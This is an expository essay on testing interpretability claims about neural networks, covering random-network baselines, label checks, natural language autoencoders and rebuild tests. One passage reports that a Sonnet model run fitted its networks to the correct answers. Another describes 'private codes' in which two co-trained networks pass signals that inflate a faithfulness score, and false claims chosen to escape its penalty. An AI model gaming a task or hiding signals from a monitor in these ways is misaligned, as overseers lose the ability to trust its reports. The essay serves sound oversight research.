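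Several incompatible explanations may also pass the same tests. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on simple logical functions and tested every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. They also found that more than one algorithm could match a network under interventions as well as in its outputs.

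Redundancy is one way this can happen. If two components can each reverse sentiment on their own, a circuit containing only either one is faithful and minimal. Overseers who found different circuits would credit different components with reversing sentiment. A completeness test would show that each circuit leaves out a component.

Two interpretations of a single state can be just as hard to separate. All the negated sentences in the 16 swaps use the word "not", so "a negator is present" and "the word 'not' is present" predict the same results. The examiner needs a sentence with "never" to tell them apart. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

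Méloux and colleagues suggest that several valid explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict and control a network. They think researchers may need stricter criteria if understanding requires a single right answer. An overseer who claims only to know what changes the output can accept two explanations that predict the same result for every change she cares about. If she claims to know which part of the network produces the output, she has to find and run an intervention for which the explanations predict different results.

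### What the overseer has to predict herself

An explanation can pass all these tests without the overseer understanding any of it, because the tests compare a written explanation with a network, which a computer can do. Much of Redwood Research's interest in causal scrubbing came from uses that wouldn't require any human or AI to understand the explanation. Such uses may help with safety, but they don't support an overseer's claim that she understands the model.

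To show that she understands the model, a person should take a closed-book test on interventions (changes to its internals). Before each run, she writes down what output she expects after the change and what should stay the same. The examiner chooses the interventions, including some that nobody ran while developing the explanation, and compares the results with her predictions.

The labels can reveal the answers. Anyone who hears that researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" can guess "Sacramento" without knowing anything about Claude. The comparison group should get the same labels as the overseer but not the rest of the explanation, and the examiner should ask questions that can't be answered from the labels alone. She might ask whether suppressing "Dallas" weakens the features for naming a capital, or whether researchers have to apply the swap more strongly when the new place is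 not a US state.

In the negation example, most people who know that a direction is labelled "negator" would predict that copying it into "The plot was terrible" makes the classifier's output positive. But an overseer who had worked out that the classifier needs something more to reverse "terrible" would predict that the output stays negative.

The examiner should also include interventions that ought to do nothing, such as a change of the same size along a random direction. If the overseer expects every change to the third layer to reverse the label, she will predict their effects incorrectly. If a random change reverses the label as often as the one she chose, her successful predictions are poor evidence that she has found the right direction.

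## Testing the interpretability tool before trusting it

The overseer of the sentiment classifier probably found a "negator" direction by training a probe or a sparse autoencoder, and a person or a language model then named it. If she accepts that label without checking it, she is relying on the tool instead of the model. An intervention can expose a wrong label, but nobody will run one for each of the tens of thousands of entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. An examiner should therefore find out how often the tool is wrong before the overseer depends on it.

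### Running the tool where there is nothing to find

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are heatmaps like the ones in the HIVE studies. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, so it could no longer recognise anything. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), the maps could still look plausible. If a map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything, it is poor evidence of what the network learned.

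The dead salmon in the title refers to a real experiment from 2009. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. They found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict social emotions, because they hadn't corrected for the number of places they tested. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, testing 1,000 places will flag about 50 by chance.

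*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately repeats the mistake with a BERT model with random weights. On 300 sentences from IMDb reviews, the model's activations appeared to correlate with the reviews' sentiment in several places, and a simple probe could predict it to some extent. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The probe is a harder problem because even a random network passes on information about its input, so a review containing "terrible" produces different activations from one containing "funny".

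The examiner therefore has to compare the tool's result with its result on random networks, as well as with guessing. Suppose a probe detects negation in the classifier's third layer 85% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the same kind of probe scores 83% on a copy with random weights, the real network's advantage over the random one is only 2 percentage points. If she makes *B* random copies and the real network beats all of them, the probability of this happening by luck is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 copies bring it just below 5%. When the researchers applied such a test to probes, some findings disappeared and others shrank considerably. For a large model, she can randomize a single block of layers or shuffle the labels the probe learns from, which takes very little compute.

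Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they compared the trained model with the same model before training, and with two versions in which they had replaced trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model and had a language model write labels for 100 randomly chosen entries from each autoencoder. The language model was then given a label and some excerpts with certain words marked, and had to judge whether those words had activated the entry.

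For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The scoring method could still detect nonsense. Its scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model new random numbers at every word, so that no word looked the same twice.

In an ordinary random network, each occurrence of "tasks" starts out as the same list of numbers, and the random layers turn it into another list that an autoencoder can recognise. One entry in a late layer of a random model responded to "tasks", and its label mentioned tasks, responsibilities and jobs. The label fairly describes when the entry is active, but the model hadn't learned anything about tasks. Other labels were bad. An entry that responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark" got a label about individuals or entities with authority over something.

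Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the label scores missed. For each entry they worked out what share *p* of its total activation fell on each word, and then calculated the entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

An entry that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some entries responded to many different words that all fitted the label. In the random models, entropy stayed low. An entry labelled "negation" that responds only to the word "not" might therefore have come from an untrained classifier. The overseer would have better evidence if the entry also responded to "never" and "no".

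Heap and colleagues say in the same paper that sparse autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models, and claim only that a high average score doesn't prove it. They also suggest that a random network performs a simple computation, which an autoencoder may describe correctly. Earlier researchers found that label scores did separate trained single-layer models from random ones, and that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. This seems a good defence of the method, but it gives an overseer no reason to assume that her particular entry is a learned feature.

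The interventions described in the previous section can also give misleading results on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2025 in which researchers found circuits in random networks and matched random networks to high-level programs. An examiner who scores an explanation highly on swaps should therefore search for an equally good explanation of a random network, using the same method and the same amount of freedom. According to the paper, many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, were statistical controls that researchers introduced one case at a time. The paper makes this point in response to the view that such failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them.

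### Testing labels on data they were not written from

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to label neurons in GPT-2. The model saw excerpts of text and a neuron's activations on them, then wrote a label for the neuron. Next, a language model used only the label to predict how active the neuron would be at each point in the text. The researchers scored the label by how closely these predictions matched the real activations.

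A label can score well by describing something that merely accompanies whatever activates the neuron. Suppose a neuron in the sentiment classifier is active whenever an excerpt contains "not", and someone labels it "criticism". Among 100 excerpts from film reviews, 50 contain "not", and 45 of those are critical. Of the 50 without "not", only 5 are critical. The label predicts the neuron's state correctly 90 times out of 100, and the correlation between prediction and activation is

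(45 × 45 − 5 × 5) / 50² = 0.8.

If the examiner then writes 100 sentences in which "not" appears equally often in praise and criticism, the correlation falls to zero. As Šekrst and Geld note, Bills and colleagues acknowledged that such a label may fail when the data change.

New excerpts from the same source don't help much. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) addressed a related worry, that a label may fit only the excerpts where an entry is most active. The researchers recalculated their scores on randomly chosen fragments and concluded that their high scores did not depend on choosing the strongest examples. But if critical reviews in a collection tend to contain "not", random fragments from that collection will show the same pattern.

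Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test labels for neurons in image classifiers using newly generated images. Their method picks neurons that respond much more strongly to some images than to typical ones. For each neuron, it groups the parts of those images that activate the neuron most and chooses candidate labels for each group from a fixed list. An image generator then creates new images from each label. The label's activation rate is the share of these new images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original images did.

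One neuron had two candidate labels, both drawn from original images that strongly activated it. Pictures generated from "curly dense coat" activated the neuron 98% of the time, while pictures generated from a label about small round whiskers did so only 26% of the time. An overseer looking at the original images would have had little reason to reject the wrong label.

The labels that Ji and colleagues kept had an average activation rate of 86%, against 58% for the best earlier method. This comparison favors the new method because they calculated its average after discarding every label that scored below the initial average. Without this verification step, the new method averaged 73%, which is a better measure of the quality of the labels it proposes. The improvement from 73% to 86% mostly shows that discarding weak labels works.

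A high activation rate also doesn't rule out every correlated label. Most pictures of curly dense coats presumably contain a dog, so the neuron might respond to dogs, or to some breeds of dog. To check, the examiner would need pictures of smooth-haired dogs and curly-haired sheep. The generator must also be able to draw the right kind of picture. When Ji and colleagues tried a network trained on satellite images, the average fell to 75%, and the generated pictures looked quite unlike real aerial views. Testing a text classifier is easier, because the examiner can write critical sentences without "not" and uncritical sentences that contain it.

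### What a natural language autoencoder is trained to do

Labels describe one neuron or dictionary entry at a time. A natural language autoencoder instead describes a whole activation in ordinary English. Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2026. As Šekrst and Geld explain it, it uses two modified copies of the target model:

1. The target model processes some text, and the researchers save its activation *h* at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network.
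2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives *h* in the place where a word would normally enter the network. It writes a description of four or five short fragments.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a better reconstruction.

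This objective doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first train both copies on Claude-written summaries of the text before each activation. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style it learned at this stage.

They report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always gave the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from *h̄*, and the reconstructions come within 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

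Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions include invented details, which are easy to catch when they concern the input text but much harder to catch when they concern the model's reasoning. They recommend reading for recurring themes and treating every description as a hypothesis that needs another test.

The researchers followed this advice in their own case studies. When a model was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description included a plan to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version, and used the difference between the two activations to alter the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, the descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to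 faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. In a third case, the descriptions suggested that a model had ignored a tool's output and reused an earlier answer, and a separate trace of the model's features supported this.

These are good results for a method that suggests hypotheses. But another method confirmed the hypotheses each time, so the results don't show that an overseer can believe an unchecked description.

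### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction can't confirm an explanation, however high the score. They imagine a description that combines two claims, that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first claim may be all that the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. If someone deletes the second claim, or replaces it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only to the extent that the edit changes the reconstruction, so a false account that produces nearly the same reconstruction gets nearly the same score. An intervention could distinguish the accounts, because they predict different effects on the output.

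One objection is that changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the reconstruction, and then what the model wrote. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that the new word picked out a different state, and that the researchers learned what that state does only by altering the model and watching its output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how the score treats true and false claims by removing claims from the descriptions one at a time. Removing a true claim about the input text generally harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false but related claim harmed it more than removing an unrelated one. This is some evidence for reconstruction, but the pattern was noisy, and the test didn't cover claims about the model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld think the results show that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right answer, which is only partly the same as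 truth. They add that the rate of invented details stayed flat during training, though it should have fallen if the objective penalised false claims enough.

This shows only that an overseer can't use the score to tell whether the descriptions are usually wrong about what a state does. She can use other methods to check descriptions of ordinary behaviour, but Šekrst and Geld point out that for a hidden objective in a deployed model, there may be no known answer to compare with.

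One proposed test divides each description into a part that identifies the model's state and a part that describes what the state does. The examiner edits the second part and reconstructs the activation from the edited description. If the activation barely changes, she marks that part as unverified. If it does change, she uses the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the model's state and checks whether the output changes as the description implies.

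### Flipping one claim at a time

A description can also be wrong about plain facts in the input text. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, checks such facts one by one. He first converts the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations into a score,

*r* = (cos(*ĥ*, *h*) − *floor*) / (1 − *floor*),

where *floor* is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations that don't belong together. A score of 0 is no better than a mismatched pair, and 1 is perfect. For a claim *c* in a description *z*, he then makes the smallest edit that turns the claim into a false alternative, reconstructs again, and calculates

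Δ*r*(*c*) = *r*(*z*) − *r*(*z* with *c* flipped).

If the drop exceeds a threshold, he calls the claim grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it. A grounded claim isn't necessarily true.

One of Dingeto's examples comes from a small model that reads templated stories, so the right answer is always known. In this story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote a description that scored 0.94, but it placed her at a market carrying a mirror and had her go on to paint and finally find a shell.

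The examiner flips "market" by replacing it with another place and changing nothing else. Suppose the floor is 0.2 and the similarity falls from 0.952 to 0.872 (these three numbers are invented to fit the published score and drop). Then the score falls from (0.952 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.94 to (0.872 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.84, a drop of 0.10. This exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so "market" counts as grounded, although Mia was never at a market.

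| Word in the description | True of the story? | Drop when flipped | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 | No |
| market | No | 0.10 | Yes |
| mirror | No | 0.11 | Yes |
| paint | No | 0.14 | Yes |
| shell | No | 0.00 | No |

The only true word made almost no difference, while three false words helped the reconstructor. "Paint" is the strangest of the three, because the activation was recorded before the part of the story about what Mia did next and so couldn't have contained that fact.

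Dingeto also audited a released natural language autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. The autoencoder's descriptions of ordinary web text scored 0.84 on average. He had a language model pick out 1,517 specific claims and flip them. Only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

These figures are lower bounds, because the flip test misses many claims that matter. In a control where Dingeto knew the activation contained a certain topic, the reconstruction method recovered it only 28% of the time. But the other tests also suggest the score mostly reflects the text's general meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions lowered the average only to 0.75, while hiding their content words lowered it to 0.04. Probes could recover the general topic from an activation about three times as accurately as specific facts. Many of the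 facts were apparently not in the activation in a form a probe could read, so the verbalizer had little to base them on.

The result depends heavily on clean edits. With one language model as editor, only 68% of the edits changed a single claim and nothing else. Most of the faulty edits also rewrote the surrounding words, which made claims look about seven times as likely to be grounded. Dingeto switched to an editor that got 99% of the edits right. An examiner running this test should read a sample of the edits before looking at the scores.

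### Private codes and the evaluator swap

"Market" helped the reconstructor even though it was false, which suggests that it had become a signal between the two networks. Because they train together, the verbalizer can come to write "market" for certain activations, and the reconstructor can learn which activations the word stands for. Dingeto calls such wording a private code. It appeared in all five of his ordinary training runs on template stories. In the affected parts of the descriptions, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true ones.

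Dingeto tests whether the code is private by replacing the evaluator with a second reconstructor, trained without ever seeing the first pair's descriptions, and repeating the flips. In the parts with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, which they would not have if the second reconstructor were simply worse. An evaluator trained on differently worded descriptions gave nearly the same result. Replacing the evaluator gives the overseer an independent score, which the original pair can't provide because one half of the tool scores the other half's output.

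The codes come from small models and artificial stories, and Dingeto doesn't find them in the released Qwen autoencoder. Paraphrasing a description should break any code in it, but the Qwen score mostly survived. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried paraphrasing and found little sign of hidden codes. On present evidence, an overseer who uses a released tool should worry more about vague descriptions with invented details than about codes. The swap is still worth doing for a new pair, because nothing in the training objective prevents codes.

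She should also not use the score to catch deliberate lies. In a test on a Pythia model with 160 million weights, Dingeto replaced true words with the false words that harmed the score least. The penalty was about 87% smaller than for random false words.

His own remedy is to change the target model by adding small predictors during training that reward it for keeping chosen facts readable in its activations. On the Pythia model, this raised the share of stated words that were true from 6% to 44%. A separate probe then ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. After the edits chosen to protect the score, the probe still succeeded 95% of the time with the extra training, but did no better than chance without it. The method helps only with facts the developer chose in advance, and an overseer can't apply it to a finished model without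 training that model further. A readable fact may also have no influence on what the model does.

### Whether the verbalizer is describing the target model

A verbalizer is a language model with a lot of general knowledge. If the target model has read "Dallas" and the description mentions Texas, the target may have worked out the state, or the verbalizer may have recognised only the city and added the state itself. The description would be the same in both cases, so the overseer can't tell from it whether the target worked out the state.

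*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, a 2025 paper by Millicent Li and colleagues, examines whether verbalizers convey privileged information, meaning something that a reader could learn only from the target's internal state. As Dingeto summarises their criticism, many of the tasks that researchers use to evaluate verbalizers can be solved without looking inside the target. A high score on those tasks is then no evidence that the verbalizer reads activations well, just as agreeing with a film-review classifier is weak evidence of understanding it.

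An examiner can check whether the verbalizer reveals more than the input text does. She gives a language model the input text and a question, gives the verbalizer the activation and the same question, and credits the verbalizer only with what it gets right that the language model doesn't. She can also give the verbalizer an activation from an unrelated text. If its answers stay the same, they didn't come from the activation.

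In one test using Dingeto's template stories, a verbalizer made 800 claims about events that the target model had not yet read, so the activations did not contain the answers. Each event had eight possible values, so guessing would produce about 700 false claims, and 698 were false. The verbalizer never left a gap, and it worded these guesses as confidently as its other claims. An examiner should include some questions of this kind to show overseers that a fluent answer may be only a guess.

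The most convincing test would use facts that the target has learned but the verbalizer can't know. The examiner could make the verbalizer from an earlier copy of the target, then teach the target some invented facts, such as the home towns of people who don't exist. If the verbalizer names the right towns from the activations alone, it must have got them from the target. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the new training may have changed the activations so much that the verbalizer can no longer read them.

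### Repeating the checks after retraining

Developers often keep training a model after someone has built interpretability tools for it. In all three runs of Dingeto's experiments, probes that had worked on a model fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The probes kept producing answers, so an overseer who didn't test them again would have had no warning.

The information was still there, in a different arrangement. Dingeto ran the old and new models on the same inputs and fitted a matrix *A* and a list of numbers *b* so that

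*h*(old) ≈ *A* *h*(new) + *b*.

After this conversion, the old probes worked as well as before in all nine cases he tried, including probes moved between separately trained models. The conversion required about 7,000 pairs of activations and no labelled examples. A rotation alone recovered only about half of what the probes had lost. His models were small, but he cites a separate 2026 study that found the same decay and the same repair in models with two and seven billion weights. To make this repair, a developer has to keep a copy of the old model, or at least its activations on a fixed set of inputs.

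The conversion can't help if the new training has removed the information. Dingeto took the Pythia model that he had trained to keep certain facts readable, and continued its training without the extra predictors. At the start, a probe could identify which of 64 words stood eight positions earlier with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 32% after 250 steps and 17% after 2,000, close to the level of a model that had never had the extra training. He fitted a new probe each time, so the drop was not due to outdated probes.

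An overseer whose probe for negation stops working after an update should therefore train a new one on labelled sentences. If the new probe works, the old one was out of date, and she can replace or convert it. If the new probe also fails, the classifier may no longer represent negation in a way a simple probe can detect, and she needs to test her claim about the third layer again from the beginning.

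## Rebuilding the model from its explanation

An explanation of the sentiment classifier can leave out a step without anyone noticing, because the classifier still performs that step when it is tested. When an examiner copies the "negator" direction from one sentence into another, the parts that the overseer forgot to mention are still working. In a rebuild test, the builder has only the explanation, not the original classifier, and must guess wherever the explanation has a gap.

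If an explanation of a model is complete, a builder should be able to use it to make a working copy, even if the explanation is dull. This test is much stricter than activation reconstruction, where a text only has to identify one internal state. Šekrst and Geld point out that a text can do that even if what it says about the state is false.

### What the examiner has to control

A builder can succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanation, so the examiner needs some rules.

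1. She limits the length of the explanation. Otherwise the overseer could hand over a list of all the weights, which would give a perfect copy and explain nothing.
2. She chooses a builder who has never seen the original or worked with the overseer.
3. She forbids training, which would find the solution for the builder.
4. She compares the copy with the original on inputs that neither the overseer nor the builder has seen. She checks whether the two give the same outputs, including the same mistakes, as well as how often each is right.
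5. She asks another builder to do the same task without the explanation, and credits the explanation only with the difference.

The last step matters because a programmer asked only to label film reviews may also write a program that adds up good and bad words and reverses them after "not". That program might agree with the classifier about as often as one built from the negation claim.

### Curve detectors written by hand

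An early rebuild, in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), followed only some of these rules. *Curve Circuits* explained how ten neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 detect curves. Neurons in early layers respond to edges at particular angles. Later neurons combine the edges into lines and slightly bent segments, and the curve neurons respond when these segments lie along a curve.

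The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but much of it is rotated copies of one pattern, so someone who understands one copy understands the others. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work in the Alignment Newsletter, estimates that this reduces how much there is to understand by a factor of about 50.

One of the researchers then set the weights of an empty network by hand, without looking at the original. His neurons responded to artificial curves of many sizes and orientations roughly as the original neurons did. But unlike the originals, they were not robust to colours and textures, so they would presumably do worse on photographs. Comparing the neurons on artificial curves alone might not have revealed this difference.

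Shah calls the result a powerful validation that at least this researcher understands the curve detectors. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) goes further, taking it as a sign that the team had correctly worked out how that part of the network is organised. Shah's conclusion seems safer. According to the credits in *Curve Circuits*, Chris Olah made the artificial network, and he had also produced the earliest account of how the curve neurons work. He could draw on unwritten knowledge that a stranger with only the article would lack. There is also no sign of a control, and edge filters like the ones he started from were already familiar to vision researchers.

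A good copy of ten neurons also can't show that those ten were the right parts to explain. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that the earlier account had missed. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that the original neurons cover the range of orientations only coarsely, and that a single feature with a circular shape can represent the whole range. Olah's network could match the neurons he had chosen and still leave out much of how InceptionV1 represents curves.

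### Rebuilding from 200 words

*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to the full procedure, but used AI agents in place of people. An agent first wrote small transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots, for 17 tasks by choosing their weights in code without any training. Thirteen of the tasks, such as multiplication and sorting, have an exact algorithm. The other four involve language, such as judging sentiment or classifying questions by the type of answer they need.

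For the greatest common divisor of two numbers, one of these networks uses a method that goes back to Euclid. It replaces the pair (*A*, *B*) with

(|*A* − *B*|, min(*A*, *B*)),

which leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged, and repeats this until one number is 0. Starting from 84 and 36, the pairs are (48, 36), (12, 36), (24, 12), (12, 12) and (0, 12), so the answer is 12.

Claude Opus 5.5 read the code of the best network for each task and described it in at most 200 words. Two fresh sessions of Opus 5.5 each rebuilt the network from the description, and a control session did the task without the description. The software couldn't prevent the builders from training their networks, so Mehta and colleagues checked afterwards by changing the task data and rerunning the code that sets the weights. The weights of all 34 rebuilt networks stayed the same, so no builder had fitted them to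 the data. The check is worthwhile because in the first part of the study, one run of a different model, Sonnet 5.5, had fitted its networks to the correct answers.

| Measure | Rebuilt from the description | Built without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new inputs, algorithmic tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Number of weights, algorithmic tasks | 1.74 times the original | 2,043 times the original |
| Correlation with the original, language tasks | 0.74 | 0.51 |

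The rebuilt networks' perfect accuracy is no evidence that the descriptions helped, because the control sessions also scored 100% on all 13 algorithmic tasks. Opus 5.5 can already multiply and sort without an explanation.

The difference in size is better evidence. For an original with 166 weights, the ratios correspond to about 290 weights with the description and about 340,000 without it. The descriptions evidently helped the builders make compact networks. But Mehta and colleagues note that the control sessions had no requirement to keep their networks small. A one-line instruction to use fewer than 500 weights might have closed much of the gap without telling the builders anything about the original. A better control would include the same size limit.

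The language tasks provide the best evidence, because the originals make mistakes there that a copy can reproduce or miss. The rebuilt networks lost about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on average, but matched the originals considerably better than the controls did. Mehta and colleagues put this advantage at 0.22, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.26. In their main text, they describe the correlations in the table as being between predictions, but in a figure caption they describe them as being between errors. Correlations between errors would be more informative, since any two accurate networks agree on most inputs.

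On the task of sorting questions, a control session could beat the original's accuracy using a list of rules with 207 million weights. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have called this a better rebuild, even though it matched the original less closely.

The descriptions also left out details. The original question sorter recognises about 400 keyword patterns, too many to list in 200 words, so its description mostly names types of keyword, and the builders had to choose the words themselves. The overseer's list of word scores raises the same problem, so the examiner should either decide in advance whether the list counts towards the word limit or give the same list to the control group.

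The best sentiment network in the study happens to resemble the negation claim. It looks for 1,515 word patterns, adds up the evidence, and, after a negator, reverses the evidence only if it is positive. A builder given the negation claim instead of an accurate description would also reverse "terrible" in "The plot was not terrible", so the copy would probably give that sentence the opposite label from the original network.

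### How much the description carried over

Mehta and colleagues also had agents write programs that predict how a person's brain responds to pictures or sounds. One 865-line program predicts activity in the visual cortex, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.488 with the recorded activity. The program was rebuilt in four sessions from a 185-word description, and the rebuilt versions averaged 0.451.

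Dividing 0.451 by 0.488 suggests that the rebuilds kept 92% of the original's performance. But a set of standard edge filters, which needs no description of this program, already reaches 0.430. The rebuilds therefore recovered only

(0.451 − 0.430) / (0.488 − 0.430)

of the improvement over those filters, which Mehta and colleagues put at 37%. An examiner who reports how much of a model's performance a copy recovers should measure it from what the builder could have done anyway.

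The researchers then removed the part of each prediction that the edge filters could explain and compared what was left. The rebuilds correlated with one another at 0.77 to 0.83, but with the original at only 0.64 to 0.69. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the builders shared a reading of the text that differed from the code. The same could easily happen with an overseer's explanation. If several people independently build the same thing from it, the explanation is clear, but it may still be wrong.

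It is hard to say how far these results would carry over to the models overseers are responsible for. The agent wrote its networks under instructions to keep them understandable, and Mehta and colleagues found that it combined known methods and didn't invent new ones. Ordinary training doesn't push a network to be understandable, so there may be no 200-word description of what it learned. Mehta and colleagues suggest approximating trained models with readable networks, but leave this to future work.

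Opus 5.5 also wrote the networks, described them, rebuilt them and did much of the auditing. Each rebuild was done in a new session, but that session had the same knowledge and habits as the one that wrote the description. The description of the multiplication network mentions a "tropical decoder" and a "zero-valued sink key". Another copy of Opus 5.5 could work from this, but most people couldn't, so the study doesn't show that a person could understand the networks from their descriptions.

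### Two ways to add on a clock

A copy can match the original on every test input and differ from it elsewhere. The network that uses Euclid's method repeats its step 1,000 times, which is enough for three-digit numbers, but it would stop too early on 5,000 and 1, which need about 5,000 steps. To rule out such differences, an examiner would need a guarantee covering every input in the range, such as a compact proof. Even a copy that always gives the same output may compute it differently.

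Some philosophers of science hold that a model explains a mechanism only if its parts correspond to parts of the mechanism. Carl Craver and David Kaplan proposed a rule of this kind in 2011. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) agrees that accurate prediction alone is not an explanation, but suggests their original rule may be too strict because it appears to require a fairly direct match between parts.

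Two mechanisms can easily be confused, and clock arithmetic is an example. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses a method now called the Clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained similar networks on the same task and found that some used a different method, which they named the Pizza.

Both methods place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock each hour takes up 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. To add 8 and 6, the Clock adds their angles to get 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, so the answer is 2. The Pizza instead takes the midpoint of the straight line between 8 and 6, which lies at 210° from the centre. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify that line to get the answer. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

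The Clock scores a candidate answer *c* with the cosine terms that Nanda and colleagues found. With *w* short for 2π*k*/*p*, each term is cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The Pizza multiplies it by an extra factor:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

This factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It depends on how far apart the two inputs are, which should be irrelevant to their sum.

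| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Difference between the inputs | Clock's score for the right answer, 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza fails on 10 + 4 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoints for 11 + 5 and 12 + 6 are also the centre, but those sums have different answers. Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite, and their networks combined several circles, with different pairs nearly opposite on each. Together, these largely hide the weakness. Someone who saw only the final answers would have little chance of telling which method a network used, and a builder could replace a Pizza network with a Clock without changing those answers.

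Zhong and colleagues distinguished Clock networks from Pizza networks by examining their scores and internals. They measured how much the right answer's score varied among input pairs with the same difference, relative to its overall variation. In a pure Pizza network, the difference determines the score, so this ratio is close to 0. It was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network and 0.85 for a typical Clock network.

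They also calculated how slightly changing each input's internal representation would affect the scores. The Pizza uses only the average of the two representations, so changing either has the same effect, whereas the Clock multiplies them, so the effects generally differ. The similarity of the two effects was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

The researchers then edited the networks to keep only one circle. When the inputs differed by certain amounts, the Pizza network now got every sum wrong, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. In the edited Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores. The Clock formula explained 75%, although the network wasn't using that method. An overseer who knew only about the Clock method could easily have taken the 75% as confirmation that the network used it.

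Whether the two methods count as different depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. A Clock may be an acceptable copy of a Pizza if an overseer claims only that her network does this, but not if she claims to know how it combines the two inputs. She should choose the level of detail before anyone builds the copy, and the examiner can then run the same interchange interventions on the copy and the original at that level.

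### A design for testing a person

No published study seems to have had people rebuild part of a trained model from someone else's explanation, so the design that follows is untested. People have worked out what unfamiliar networks do. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* recounts how hackathon participants took apart networks set by the researcher Stephen Casper and inferred the rule behind the training labels, which was later confirmed as correct. In Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, a student solves a puzzle network after noticing that all its weights are whole numbers. But these solvers could inspect the network throughout, so their success doesn't show whether an explanation is enough without the network, which is what a rebuild test would measure.

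A test for a human overseer should have two parts. In the first, she builds the component herself, closed-book, as Olah did with the curve detectors. If she can't program, she may dictate to a programmer who adds nothing of their own. In the second, she writes an explanation of at most 200 words from memory, and strangers try to build the component from it. If only she succeeds, she knows more than she wrote down. If only the strangers succeed, she may have memorised a tool's output without understanding it.

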